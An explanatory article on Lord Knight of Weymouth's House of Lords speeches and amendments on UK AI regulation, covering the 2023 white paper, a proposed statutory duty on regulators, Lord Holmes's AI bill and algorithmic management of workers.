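# Lord Knight of Weymouth on UK AI Regulation in the House of Lords

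## Who is Lord Knight, and what choice about AI regulation was Parliament facing?

Jim Knight, Lord Knight of Weymouth, is a Labour politician who sits in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He was MP for South Dorset from 2001 to 2010 and a minister for the last five of those years. Since 2023 he has spoken often in the Lords about how the UK should regulate artificial intelligence, first under a Conservative government and, from July 2024, under a Labour one. In most of those debates, peers disagreed about whether existing regulators could deal with AI under the laws they already enforced or whether Parliament should pass new ones.

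### Career and place in the House

Knight was schools minister from May 2006 to June 2009, then employment minister at the Department for Work and Pensions until Labour lost power in May 2010. He lost his seat at the same election and became a life peer on 23 June 2010, according to *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, a profile on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. From 2014 to 2021 he worked for the education company TES, later as its chief education officer. He still returns to schools and jobs when he talks about AI.

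Lord Knight's experience of technology law comes mostly from committees. UK Parliament's *Lord Knight of Weymouth* lists him as a member of the Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee from June 2019, the joint committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill from July 2021, and the Lords Communications and Digital Committee from 31 January 2024. He joined the Communications and Digital Committee after it had finished its report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so he played no part in the report's findings.

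He also co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, an informal group of MPs and peers. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, supports the group and has drafted amendments that Knight backed. This partly explains why he so often speaks about automated decision-making at work, which is the use of software to hire, manage or fire people with little human involvement.

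For part of 2023, Knight spoke for Labour as well as for himself. In a February 2025 debate on regulations made under the Online Safety Act, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), he told the Lords that he had served on the Labour front bench during the Act's passage. Lord Parkinson, the Conservative minister who had taken the bill through the House, confirmed it that evening. The exact dates are hard to establish because the profile of Knight's formal posts doesn't list the role, and the last shadow post it lists ends in July 2014. Parallel Parliament's list of his debates on digital, culture, media and sport shows that he spoke at the bill's committee and report stages between May and September 2023. By December 2023, when he opened for Labour on a data bill because a colleague was ill, he was calling himself a temporary substitute from the back benches.

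Frontbenchers speak for their party, but Knight has made nearly all his speeches on AI since November 2023 as a backbencher, giving his own views. He has also voted against the Labour majority twice in 212 divisions since the 2024 election, according to the profile, once on online safety regulations and once on the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

### The AI interests he declares

Peers must register outside interests and declare the relevant ones when they speak. Most of the dates below come from *Lord Knight of Weymouth*, which copies his entries in the Lords register, and *Jim Knight*, a Companies House entry in the official register of companies.

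| Organisation | What it does | Knight's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Century-Tech | Uses AI to tailor learning to individual children | Director since 14 September 2021, now chair |
| Educate Ventures Research | Advises schools and educators on AI | Director since 1 November 2021 |
| Goodnotes | Makes an AI note-taking app | Client of Suklaa, the consultancy he co-owns; declared in the House by November 2024 |
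| Good Future Foundation | Charity that helps teachers understand AI | Trustee; registered 18 April 2024 |

Westminster Brief's *Lord Knight of Weymouth* shows that he was still declaring Century-Tech, Goodnotes and the Good Future Foundation on 5 June 2026. Until October 2023, Suklaa's clients also included Merlyn Mind, which develops a digital assistant for teachers. Since January 2025 he has been a senior adviser to DGA Group, a global advisory firm, helping its staff with public affairs work. The register entry lists none of DGA's clients.

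None of the four organisations in the table develops large language models, as Knight said in a November 2024 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). He said that two of them advise others on using AI, and that Century-Tech and Goodnotes use such models to improve their products. Rules about AI in classrooms or about pupils' data would therefore apply to businesses he chairs or advises, but rules for the companies that train the largest models would not.

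His directorships don't fully explain his views, though. In November 2024, speaking as the chair of an AI company, he complained that financial regulation stops firms from listing their data as an asset on the balance sheet. Changing that would help companies like Century-Tech. But a month later he spoke for an amendment to create a code of practice on children's data in education, which would have constrained the same kind of company. He told the committee that his interests had made him unsure whether to support the amendment, but that he had added his name in the end.

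### The white paper of March 2023

A white paper is a statement of government policy, often a forerunner of legislation. The one that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented on 29 March 2023 proposed to manage without legislation, at least to begin with. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers set out five principles for AI in every sector of the economy:

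- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, with someone continually checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI and, in proportion to the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
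- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The last of these added no legal remedies for people with a grievance, because the government said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage.

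Ministers kept the principles out of statute, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response as the technology changed. They also argued that the risk depends on how people use AI, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. This reasoning led to sector-led regulation, in which existing regulators oversee how AI is used in their own fields, under the laws they already enforce.

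Those regulators' main jobs were to apply the principles to uses of AI within their remits, issue guidance on how the principles fitted with existing law, and produce joint guidance for businesses that answer to more than one of them. The government illustrated joint guidance with a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists candidates and may discriminate. The equality, data protection and employment agency regulators would jointly advise such a firm on checking for bias and letting applicants contest a result. A team inside government would monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps.

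Ministers admitted that existing law had gaps. The House of Lords Library (2023), in a briefing for a debate that July, cited the government's examples that equality law already covered discriminatory outcomes, but that it was unclear whether consumer law gave the right protection for products containing AI.

The government did not rule out legislation. After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to place a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had considered a principle such as fairness, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. If monitoring suggested that the voluntary system was working, ministers would not introduce the duty. In the July debate, Viscount Camrose, the Lords minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy,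 called the white paper a "first step" and said the government was ready to go further if needed (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

### The response of February 2024

On 6 February 2024, the UK government responded to the consultation on its white paper, ten months after publishing it. The response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), kept the principles voluntary and put the duty to have regard to them "under review". Ministers asked some regulators to publish, by 30 April 2024, the AI risks in their sectors, what they were doing to address them, whether they had the skills to do so and what they planned for the following year. Ministers also offered £10 million to build those skills and promised to review whether regulators had the powers they needed.

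Computer Weekly (2024) reported that the technology industry welcomed this, but Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, saw "very little movement" from the original proposals. That seems right about the five principles, but the government did shift on the most powerful models. It now accepted that every country would ultimately need some mandatory measures. It also set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop what it called highly capable general-purpose AI, but gave no date for introducing them.

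### Four ways to regulate

Peers were choosing among four approaches, which can be combined. By February 2024 the government was running a voluntary system while keeping open the option of introducing a duty on regulators and rules for developers.

Voluntary principles let expert regulators act quickly. A medicines regulator knows more about medical devices than any general AI law could contain, and it can revise guidance without waiting for Parliament. Industry strongly supported starting with voluntary principles. But nobody is required to follow them. Some regulators told the government that they lacked a statutory basis even for considering the principles, although the scheme depends on regulators to apply them.

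A legal duty on existing regulators would answer that complaint. It would give them a clear mandate while leaving the judgment to them, and some businesses and regulators had asked for something firmer than a voluntary scheme. The government hesitated because it thought legislating while it was still working out its approach would reduce its flexibility. The duty can also be criticised as too weak, because a regulator can have regard to a principle and then decide to do nothing, and the duty gives it no new powers over a problem outside its remit.

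The main reason for wanting a new cross-sector authority is that some problems fall outside every existing regulator's remit. Margaret Beels, the director of labour market enforcement, wrote to a Commons committee in April 2023 that AI needed collaboration between regulators and that there was "no vehicle or champion" for it. Knight later quoted her letter to ministers. Beels was asking for co-ordination, and a new authority is only one way to provide it. Others went further. The Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter that March calling for a pause in the development of giant AI models, wanted national AI agencies. Tony Blair and William Hague proposed a national laboratory to act as the "brain" of a future AI regulator. The government had already opposed a new regulator in the white paper, arguing that it would bring complexity and confusion and would probably conflict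 with existing expert regulators.

Binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models would regulate AI during development, before it reaches any particular sector. The government itself probably made the clearest case for them in 2024, when it argued that one flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in healthcare and recruitment at once, and that the organisations using the model may be badly placed to find it. It gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased hiring data. When a rejected candidate sues for discrimination, the law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable, although it had no part in building the model.

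Ministers argued against such rules, saying that governments did not yet understand the risks well enough and might impose the wrong measures. They preferred to rely for the time being on voluntary testing agreements from the Bletchley summit of November 2023. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had objected to the proposed pause, arguing that bad actors would ignore it and gain an advantage. A similar worry applies to any rule that only one country enforces. When Labour took office in 2024, it nevertheless promised the kind of rules these ministers had opposed.

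### What a peer can say, and when

Knight gave his views on these options in several kinds of proceeding, which allow different amounts of argument. An oral question allows the least. The peer puts a question printed in advance, hears the minister's answer and asks one follow-up, and other members then join in for the rest of the roughly ten minutes. On 30 July 2024 Knight asked what plans the government had to regulate AI, and used his follow-up to ask about deepfakes in elections. Because he had only one follow-up, that choice doesn't show that he had lost interest in workers or in regulators' powers.

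At second reading, the House debates the general purpose of a bill. Members can raise a wide range of issues and criticise what the bill leaves out, but they cannot yet amend the text. In his speech on the Data (Use and Access) Bill in November 2024, Knight covered NHS records, bereavement services, the energy use of AI and hiring by algorithm.

Committee stage is narrower, because a speaker has to keep to the amendment under discussion and the amendment has to fit the bill. Knight therefore made some of his arguments about AI at work in debates on competition law. He said in January 2024 that an employment bill might have been the place for them, but the government had not brought one forward. Many committee amendments are "probing", meaning that the member wants an explanation from the minister more than a change in the law. That month Knight moved one to make the competition regulator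 consult the bodies that enforce labour standards. He said the minister had failed to address the point, then withdrew the amendment. The withdrawal is little guide to how strongly he held the view, because the bill was in Grand Committee, where members do not vote.

In a short debate, a member puts a question to the government, speakers share an hour or an hour and a half, and a minister replies without a vote. No bill is needed, so the format suits a peer who wants to press for a law that nobody has drafted yet. If many peers speak, each may have only a few minutes, which is enough to state a position but seldom enough to defend its details.

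## Did he want the white paper's principles written into law?

Knight wanted the white paper's principles written into law in a limited form. On 19 December 2023 he told the Lords that he supported a legal duty on regulators to have regard to them. He did not ask Parliament to turn them into rules that companies would have to obey. He spent two sentences on the proposal in a long speech on a data protection bill, and presented it as his own view although he was opening the debate for Labour.

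### Whose speech was it?

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was a Conservative attempt to loosen the data protection rules that the UK had kept after leaving the EU. Knight opened for Labour in place of Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who was ill. In the *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate* in Hansard, Parliament's official record, he says he based the speech partly on Lord Bassam of Brighton's early drafts and partly on his own thoughts. So a reader can't assume that the whole speech gives either Knight's own view or Labour's.

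His pronouns are some guide to whether he was speaking for Labour or for himself. He said "we" when he backed Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (independent) peer, on protecting the code that governs children's data, and when he listed the changes Labour would seek, such as a clear definition of high-risk data processing. He said "I" about data trusts, which he had argued for elsewhere as a way to build public trust and earn money for taxpayers from public data. He also said "I" about letting people leave their personal data to their heirs, and about the workplace amendments he planned to table. He was more explicit about the duty, saying "I personally support" it, and then asked the minister, Viscount Camrose, to work on it with him.

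Lord Bassam closed for Labour three hours later. In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2023), he complained that the bill "tinkers rather than reforms" and wanted workers to have human review when an algorithm makes a decision about them. He mentioned Knight by name and took up several of his points, but not the duty. That suggests Knight meant "personally" literally, though it doesn't show that Labour opposed the idea.

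### Three regulators, three laws

The duty was part of a broader plan to strengthen existing regulators. Knight pointed out that the Online Safety Act had strengthened Ofcom, the communications regulator, to oversee technology companies and the effects of their algorithms. A second bill, then before Parliament, would strengthen the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) against companies with too much market power. He wanted the data bill to strengthen the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, to better regulate the data used in AI.

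He didn't call for a new AI regulator in this speech. But his plan required more from Parliament than the government's voluntary scheme did, because each regulator would get its powers from a new law. The duty itself would only give regulators a common set of principles to consider when using the powers they had, not any powers over companies.

Knight had distrusted the main alternative, individual consent, for years. He quoted his own speech from October 2017, which said that "consent in its current form is dead". People who agree to hand over their data cannot foresee what a company will build by combining it with everyone else's. If that is right, someone else has to protect them, which is a reason to want stronger regulators.

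The plan has a weakness when one person holds data across several sectors, as a question Knight had asked five weeks earlier shows. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cites Elon Musk, who held data on public opinion through Twitter, on transport through Tesla and on communications through his satellites, and asks Camrose whether the government might need to regulate data ownership across sectors. Camrose replies that no single country could easily legislate for that example and that the work has to be international. Three regulators with separate remits could each examine one of Musk's businesses without considering the data he held across all three.

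### What he said was wrong with the bill

Citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, Knight said that the bill brought no new oversight of biometric technology or of foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems on which companies build other products. He also said that it weakened already limited safeguards for people affected by automated decisions and failed to give regulators the tools they needed to carry out the government's own plans for AI.

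Other peers made much the same complaint about safeguards. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covers a debate on 4 December, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones puts it to Camrose in almost the same words. In Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a campaign group's summary of the later debate, the Labour peer Baroness Young of Old Scone says something very similar. According to Bassam, campaigners had sent peers a record number of briefings, so a shared briefing is the most likely source.

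The dispute was about Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, the main law on automated decision-making. Clement-Jones said the bill would replace it with provisions that reduced human review. Camrose answered that people would have the right to know about significant decisions made solely by automated means, to ask for human review and to have mistakes corrected. His answer did not cover decisions partly made by a person. If a manager glances at an automated shortlist and approves it, a rejected applicant's rights depend on whether the glance counts as "meaningful human involvement", and the bill let ministers adjust that term by regulation. Clement-Jones said Knight wanted Article 22 to cover partly automated decisions too, but Knight's speech as printed in Hansard contains no such passage.

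Knight was only partly right about regulators' tools. The bill would have let the Information Commissioner require people to attend interviews when he suspected a breach, which could have helped him investigate an AI company. But Camrose conceded that data protection law regulates AI only where personal data is involved, and said it would not be effective to regulate AI solely through that law.

This was a fair argument against putting all the rules for AI into a data bill, but it didn't address the proposed duty on every public regulator, which would have reached well beyond data protection. Camrose offered in general terms to talk to peers about the bill and said the government's response to its white paper consultation would come "imminently". He said nothing about the duty and did not take up Knight's invitation to work on it.

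Knight had a practical reason for using this bill. In a briefing for peers, *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, Tennison called it the only legislation of that Parliament directly relevant to AI regulation, and said that parts of it ran counter to the white paper. According to Wilkins (2025), in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*, the bill fell before becoming law when the government called the 2024 election, and Labour replaced it with a revised version.

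### Others who wanted the duty

Ministers had already suggested the duty in the white paper, so Knight was asking them to get on with something they expected to do. In its response to the consultation, published seven weeks after his speech, the UK government reported that most of those who answered the question agreed that a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out, and around a third wanted further targeted legislation. Others warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation. Ministers said they still anticipated introducing one but would "not rush to legislate". Knight and Camrose therefore differed mostly on timing, although ministers also kept the right to drop the duty altogether.

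Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer and engineer, made a similar proposal before Knight did. In a debate on 24 July 2023, reproduced in Hansard's *Motion to Take Note* (2023), he asked ministers to put the five principles on a statutory footing "as a minimum". He also wanted funding for regulators and a new public research organisation for AI, because he thought the government could not regulate something it didn't adequately understand. He spoke of giving regulators "enhanced powers", which goes further than a duty to have regard to the principles.

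Clement-Jones said in the same debate that the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation". Bassam, speaking for Labour, called for the precautionary principle and asked what framework the minister had in mind, but did not commit the party to a duty. He answered several speakers by name, but not Knight. This is not evidence of what Knight thought that summer.

Lord Harper, a former Conservative cabinet minister, also supported the proposal. On 4 June 2026 he called for "a relatively short piece of legislation" that would give existing regulators the duty to adopt the principles, according to Hansard (2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted Parliament to act much faster than it had on online safety.

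Harper and Knight wanted much the same mechanism but emphasised different things. Harper said that regulators should balance the principles against their existing duties on growth and innovation. Knight introduced his version by complaining that the bill left regulators without the tools to carry out the government's plans for AI. Under either version, a regulator could weigh fairness against growth and take no action on a new product.

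### What the duty would change

For example, Ofqual, the exams regulator, can already consider whether AI marking of exams is fair and whether pupils can challenge it. The duty would require Ofqual to consider this and to be able to show that it had. If it ignored the question altogether, a pupil could presumably ask a court to review its conduct.

The duty would bind Ofqual but not the company that wrote the marking software. It also would not settle what Ofqual should do when principles conflict. The white paper gave the example of a regulator that cannot easily judge whether an algorithm is fair without sensitive personal data about the people it affects. Ministers wanted regulators to use their judgment in such cases.

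Some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, gave an example in March 2024 from education, Knight's own field. Young asked which of the Department for Education, Ofsted, Ofqual and the Office for Students was looking at AI for marking homework or for home tuition. He had searched the government's documents for a list of all the UK's regulators and what they regulate, without finding one. It would be hard to check that "all public regulators" were obeying a duty without such a list.

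Even a willing regulator may lack the legal powers it needs. The UK government itself gave the example of self-driving vehicles. The existing rules keep roads safe by licensing human drivers, so they don't work when software does the driving, and regulators could not fix that by themselves. Having regard to safety would not have let them license the software.

The largest gap concerns the companies that build foundation models. Knight had complained that the data bill did nothing about these models, but his duty on regulators would not have done much about them either, because no existing regulator was responsible for the models themselves. In February 2024 ministers sketched a different approach, in which they would identify the most powerful models by computing power and capability tests, and any future law would directly require the developers to follow the principles. Such a law could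 operate alongside a duty on regulators, and Knight later also called for a regulatory response to the most advanced AI.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, wanted more than a duty. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill, in November 2023, and the Lords debated it at second reading on 22 March 2024. He explained its main clauses in Hansard's *Second Reading*:

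- Clause 1 would create an AI authority to look across existing regulators and laws, judge whether they could cope with AI and find the gaps.
- Clause 2 would put principles taken largely from the white paper into statute, and would require their application to be proportionate.
- Clause 3 would provide for sandboxes, in which companies try out products on real customers under a regulator's supervision.
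- Clause 4 would make organisations give someone the role of AI responsible officer, answerable for safe, ethical and unbiased use.
- Clause 5 would require labels on goods and services that use AI, and would make companies report to the authority any third-party data or intellectual property they used.
- Clause 6 would require public engagement.
- Clause 8 would allow regulations to create offences and fines.

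Holmes insisted he was not proposing a huge regulator. The authority he wanted would not have been much bigger in scope than the co-ordinating unit ministers were setting up inside DSIT, but it would have had a statutory basis. It would have looked for gaps left by a duty on existing regulators. The clauses on officers and labels would have placed obligations directly on companies.

Peers disagreed most about the authority. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, could not support the bill because of it. She wanted existing regulators "equipped and empowered" and proper safety tests for the riskiest models, and she feared that extensive rules would protect the largest technology companies from competition. This was close to what Knight had argued in December. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, took the opposite view. He said that a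 regulator with too much on its agenda would produce something "dilute and feeble", and that people with the right expertise would be scarce. His objection also applies to Knight's plan, and some respondents to the government's consultation shared his worry about resources.

As a compromise, Kidron asked ministers to put the contents of an AI bill into the data bill if they would not accept the AI bill itself. Knight had tried to use the data bill to introduce his proposed duty.

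Camrose resisted most of it. He thought a co-ordinating unit in DSIT was enough for now, that AI responsible officers could become a disproportionate burden, and that labelling technology was too immature for a legal requirement. He was more forthcoming about the duty than he had been with Knight, saying in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* that the government anticipated "having to introduce a statutory duty on regulators", but only after a period of trying the principles without one. At third reading in May he said the government did not support the bill, though it was not ruling out new law.

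Labour's frontbench was warmer but still rather vague. Baroness Twycross, standing in for Lord Leong at second reading, supported the principles behind the bill but said Labour remained "open-minded" about the solution. She regretted that the white paper proposed no new AI regulator to oversee its framework. She promised a regulatory innovation office and said Labour would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI. According to Hansard's *Third Reading*, Leong later promised that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Neither committed Labour to the duty Knight proposed for regulators, and the party's firmest promises were about AI companies.

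Knight is not on the list of 21 speakers that UK Parliament published for second reading, and only Holmes, Leong, Camrose and Empey spoke at third reading. His absence does not show whether he supported or opposed the authority Holmes proposed. Peers miss debates for many reasons, and Leong, who is on the published list, missed second reading through illness.

The bill passed the Lords and went to the Commons, but it fell with the 2024 election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. He also tried a narrower amendment to put the principles on a statutory basis for AI at work, which Holmes described as one of the most important areas to cover.

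Clement-Jones drafted a private member's bill on automated decisions by public bodies. Hansard's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill* records him telling the House in late 2024 that the bill was coming up on 13 December. Knight had said in December 2023 that Labour might seek safeguards in the same area. His remark shows a shared concern, but not an endorsement of the bill, which did not yet exist.

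In June 2026 Holmes was still asking for a cross-sector AI law, and peers were still arguing about whether existing regulators were enough. In the debate where Harper proposed his short Act, which Westminster Brief reproduces, his Conservative colleague Baroness Harding doubted that individual regulators could settle the moral and social questions on their own. She wanted a commission like Mary Warnock's in the 1980s, which led to the law on embryo research. Lord Tarassenko had drafted a private member's bill to make the AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced models, an independent statutory body, but it had not come up in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority.

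## What did he think the Bletchley summit left out?

Lord Knight complained on 22 January 2024 that the Bletchley summit had "totally ignored" the risks to workers. He was speaking in committee on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, and wanted the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to examine how the largest technology companies affect the people who work under their software.

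Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration with the EU (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gave developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They backed joint testing of the next generation of models against national security, safety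 and societal risks (UK government, 2023). The software that sets a warehouse worker's pace need not be a frontier model, so this testing could easily miss it.

"Totally" was too strong, judging by Knight's own earlier speech. On 14 November 2023, in the debate on the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, he said that AI would "largely disrupt the labour market" and that "we heard" this from the summit. The two speeches can be reconciled, because in November he was talking about machines deskilling workers and changing which jobs exist, and in January mostly about how employers already used algorithms to control their staff. He didn't draw that distinction himself.

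In November he thought the main omission was education. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the House that people would keep an advantage over machines only by being more creative, caring and inventive, and that entries for GCSE design and technology had more than halved since 2009. He doubted that the government's "warm words" on making AI safe would amount to anything. He also wanted to explore data trusts, in which trustees manage pooled data for the people it came from. He did not yet propose rules for AI at work.

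### From the Factory Acts to the Amazon warehouse

Knight began his January argument with the Industrial Revolution, which he said created wealth and new opportunities but also harmed workers and the environment. Trade unions grew up in response, and Parliament took "quite a while" to pass the Factory Acts, which regulated hours and conditions in factories. He thought Parliament might be making the same mistake. The comparison is a reason to act early, but it gives little help in choosing a regulator, because the Factory Acts were labour laws with their own inspectors and Knight was speaking on a competition bill.

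He then described employers who hire, manage and perhaps fire people by algorithm, particularly in low-paid and insecure work. He drew on *The Amazonian Era*, a study of the logistics sector by the Institute for the Future of Work (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2024). He said that Amazon's drivers knock and leave because they have no time to wait for someone to open the door, and that workers in the big warehouses wear devices that time their toilet breaks. He called this kind of management "dehumanising". Exam markers, whose work takes knowledge and reflection, had also told him that software managed them by the number of scripts they got through.

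His evidence that algorithms were firing people was weak. He said that people "may well be" losing their jobs this way, but his example was Amazon's resistance to recognising the GMB union, which was a dispute about who could bargain for the workers.

Workers might normally negotiate over such practices, but Knight said few people in the digital economy belong to a union, so collective bargaining did little for them. The bill would not help them either, because it treated people as users and consumers. Someone who both shops at Amazon and packs its parcels would be protected only as a customer. Knight added that there was plenty of data on how technology affects consumers but very little on how it affects the same people at work. He wanted Parliament to set "a floor of minimum standards" for vulnerable workers across the economy.

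### Five amendments to a competition bill

The bill would let the CMA give a company "strategic market status" if it had substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The CMA could then impose rules on how the company behaved in that activity and fine it for breaking them. The Institute for the Future of Work drafted five amendments to bring workers into this system, with help from the parliamentary group that Knight co-chairs.

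Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat, moved the first of the five amendments and spoke to the others. He said he had expected Knight to introduce them, but a "glitch in timing" meant he had to do it himself. The House of Lords' list of amendments for committee, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill*, shows only Clement-Jones's name on them, though Knight said he had hoped to add his. Viscount Camrose, the minister, opposed all five.

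| Amendment | What it would have done | Camrose's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Let a substantial effect on UK work count as the link to the UK that the CMA needs before it can designate a company | The link would rest on effects unrelated to competition |
| 18 and 23 | Let the CMA make a designated company assess its social and environmental effects, including working conditions in its supply chain | New burdens could slow down enforcement |
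| 56 | Treat a substantial adverse effect on jobs or working conditions as an adverse effect on competition, which would allow the CMA to intervene | The CMA would lose its focus on competition |
| 61 | Let the CMA require an algorithmic impact assessment that covered jobs and working conditions | The CMA could already investigate effects on competition and consumers, and had no tools for dealing with anything else it found |

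An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured check of how an automated system affects people. Clement-Jones offered the Institute's own version as a model. Its ten headings include fair pay, dignity and autonomy, and it involves workers and their representatives from design through to use, with monitoring afterwards. For example, a delivery company planning new routing software would ask its drivers whether the target times allowed for a break, and would check again once the software was running.

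### Could the regulator demand an assessment?

Knight put this question to Camrose, who first said that the CMA did "have power and remit to request an algorithmic impact assessment". Camrose then said he believed the assessment had to be aimed at understanding anti-competitive behaviour, and said he would take advice. On that view, the CMA could ask how Amazon's software ranks rival sellers, but could ask how it treats warehouse staff only if that affected competition.

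Camrose also said that the CMA could refer workplace problems to a better-placed regulator. Knight asked which regulators he meant. Camrose named those for data protection, finance and communications, "or indeed regulators with oversight of employment law". Clement-Jones replied that there was "nobody to pass this parcel to" and withdrew the amendment.

Camrose's objection about remit was a good one against Amendment 56, which would have treated badly deteriorating working conditions as harm to competition even in a market with many rivals. Competition specialists would also have had to judge matters such as whether a packing target is safe. The objection is weaker against Amendment 61, which mostly concerned information. Camrose said that the CMA could and should tell other regulators about problems it came across outside its remit, but it would come across fewer of them if it could not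 ask about them.

Competition also affects working conditions. A dominant employer can hold down pay because its staff have few other places to work. The government partly accepted this. A week later Lord Offord, another Conservative minister, told the committee that the CMA was already acting against firms that fixed wages and could consider effects on workers "where they relate to competition".

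The amendments had a bigger weakness that Camrose did not raise, which was that the conduct rules would apply only to a few designated companies. At the bill's second reading in December, Knight had suggested keeping six in mind: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance (Hansard, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*). Amazon's packers might have gained something from the amendments, but the exam markers almost certainly would not. Setting minimum standards across the economy would have required something like the employment bill that the government had promised but not introduced.

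### A second attempt a week later

Knight got the idea for Amendment 73A from Camrose's remark about other regulators. He moved it on 29 January with the support of Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron. The amendment, printed in the House of Lords' *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2024), would have required the CMA to take reasonable steps to consult four bodies when they might hold relevant information: the Office of Labour Market Enforcement, the Health and Safety Executive, the Employment Agency Standards Directorate and the tax authority, HMRC. Those bodies could also have asked the CMA to act.

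Baroness Harding, a Conservative who usually agreed with Knight on digital questions, thought that regulators needed clear responsibilities and that looking after workers who lose out from new technology was the government's job. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the CMA, complained of "'take note' and 'have regard' confetti", as Hansard records. He argued that such duties distract regulators from their main job and make them harder to hold to account. He was speaking about a number of regulators, but his argument also applies to Knight's December proposal for a duty to have regard to the white paper's principles.

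Knight replied that his critics were answering the previous week's debate about remit, when this one was about co-operation. That was mostly fair, but the last part of his amendment again counted a significant impact on work as an effect on competition, so remit was still in dispute.

Lord Offord said that nothing in law stopped the regulators from co-operating and that the amendment might duplicate the work of the director of labour market enforcement. Knight replied by citing the letter in which the director, Margaret Beels, had complained that nobody was leading such co-operation on AI. He also said, in Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate* (2024), that the best answer to the gap would be "a single powerful labour market regulator" in place of several weak ones. In December he had been content to strengthen existing regulators, but for the labour market he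 wanted a new one, though it would have had no general authority over AI.

Labour's frontbench was closer to him on this than on the duty. On 22 January Lord Bassam supported the five amendments, at least in general terms. A week later Lord Leong said "we really support Amendment 73A", according to Hansard, but he also warned against regulation that would stifle innovation.

### Workplace amendments to the data bills

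The data protection bill was a better fit because it would cover any employer that processed personal data. Knight had said in December that he would try to amend it to address automated decisions at work. A House of Lords amendment paper of 20 March 2024 lists his name below that of Labour frontbencher Baroness Jones of Whitchurch on a new section called "Algorithmic impact assessment at work".

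It would have applied before an employer began high-risk data processing that was likely to affect matters such as pay, health, equality or access to a job. The employer would have had to:

- identify the people and groups likely to be affected;
- set up a process for evaluating the risks, and record the measures and methods it chose;
- provide for those people or their representatives to be consulted;
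- take reasonable and proportionate steps in response to what it found;
- give them a summary on request, and a way to seek further documents.

This was much closer to Knight's floor of standards than anything in the competition bill. An exam board that used high-risk software to manage its markers would have had to consult them, whatever its size or market share. But the employer would have carried out its own assessment, and the text did not require it to publish the result or get approval before using the system. The Information Commissioner could issue guidance on how to carry out the assessment.

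Lord Bassam spoke to the amendment in committee on 25 March, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), which had supported it. The bill fell with the general election.

Amendment 59, a related proposal, would have required ministers to have regard to ten principles for digital technology at work whenever they changed the rules on automated decisions. One was that workers should always know when and why an employer is using an algorithmic system. In the House of Lords list of amendments, only Baroness Jones and Lord Clement-Jones put their names to it. Knight may well have agreed with it, since it resembled the duty he proposed for regulators.

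Clement-Jones carried on under the Labour government. He alone signed an amendment to the next data bill that asked ministers to report on how AI and automated decisions affected workers, according to the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. When Labour introduced an Employment Rights Bill, the kind of law Knight had said was missing, Clement-Jones again moved amendments on AI at work, as IFOW records. On 21 July 2025 the Lords was still hearing calls for compulsory assessments before employers introduce AI, according to Hansard's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025).

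### Elon Musk's data and the reach of UK law

Knight also wanted to apply competition law to data ownership. He had asked about Elon Musk's data on 14 November 2023, the same day he spoke on the King's Speech. Camrose replied that no one country could easily legislate for such a case, and pointed to work with the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

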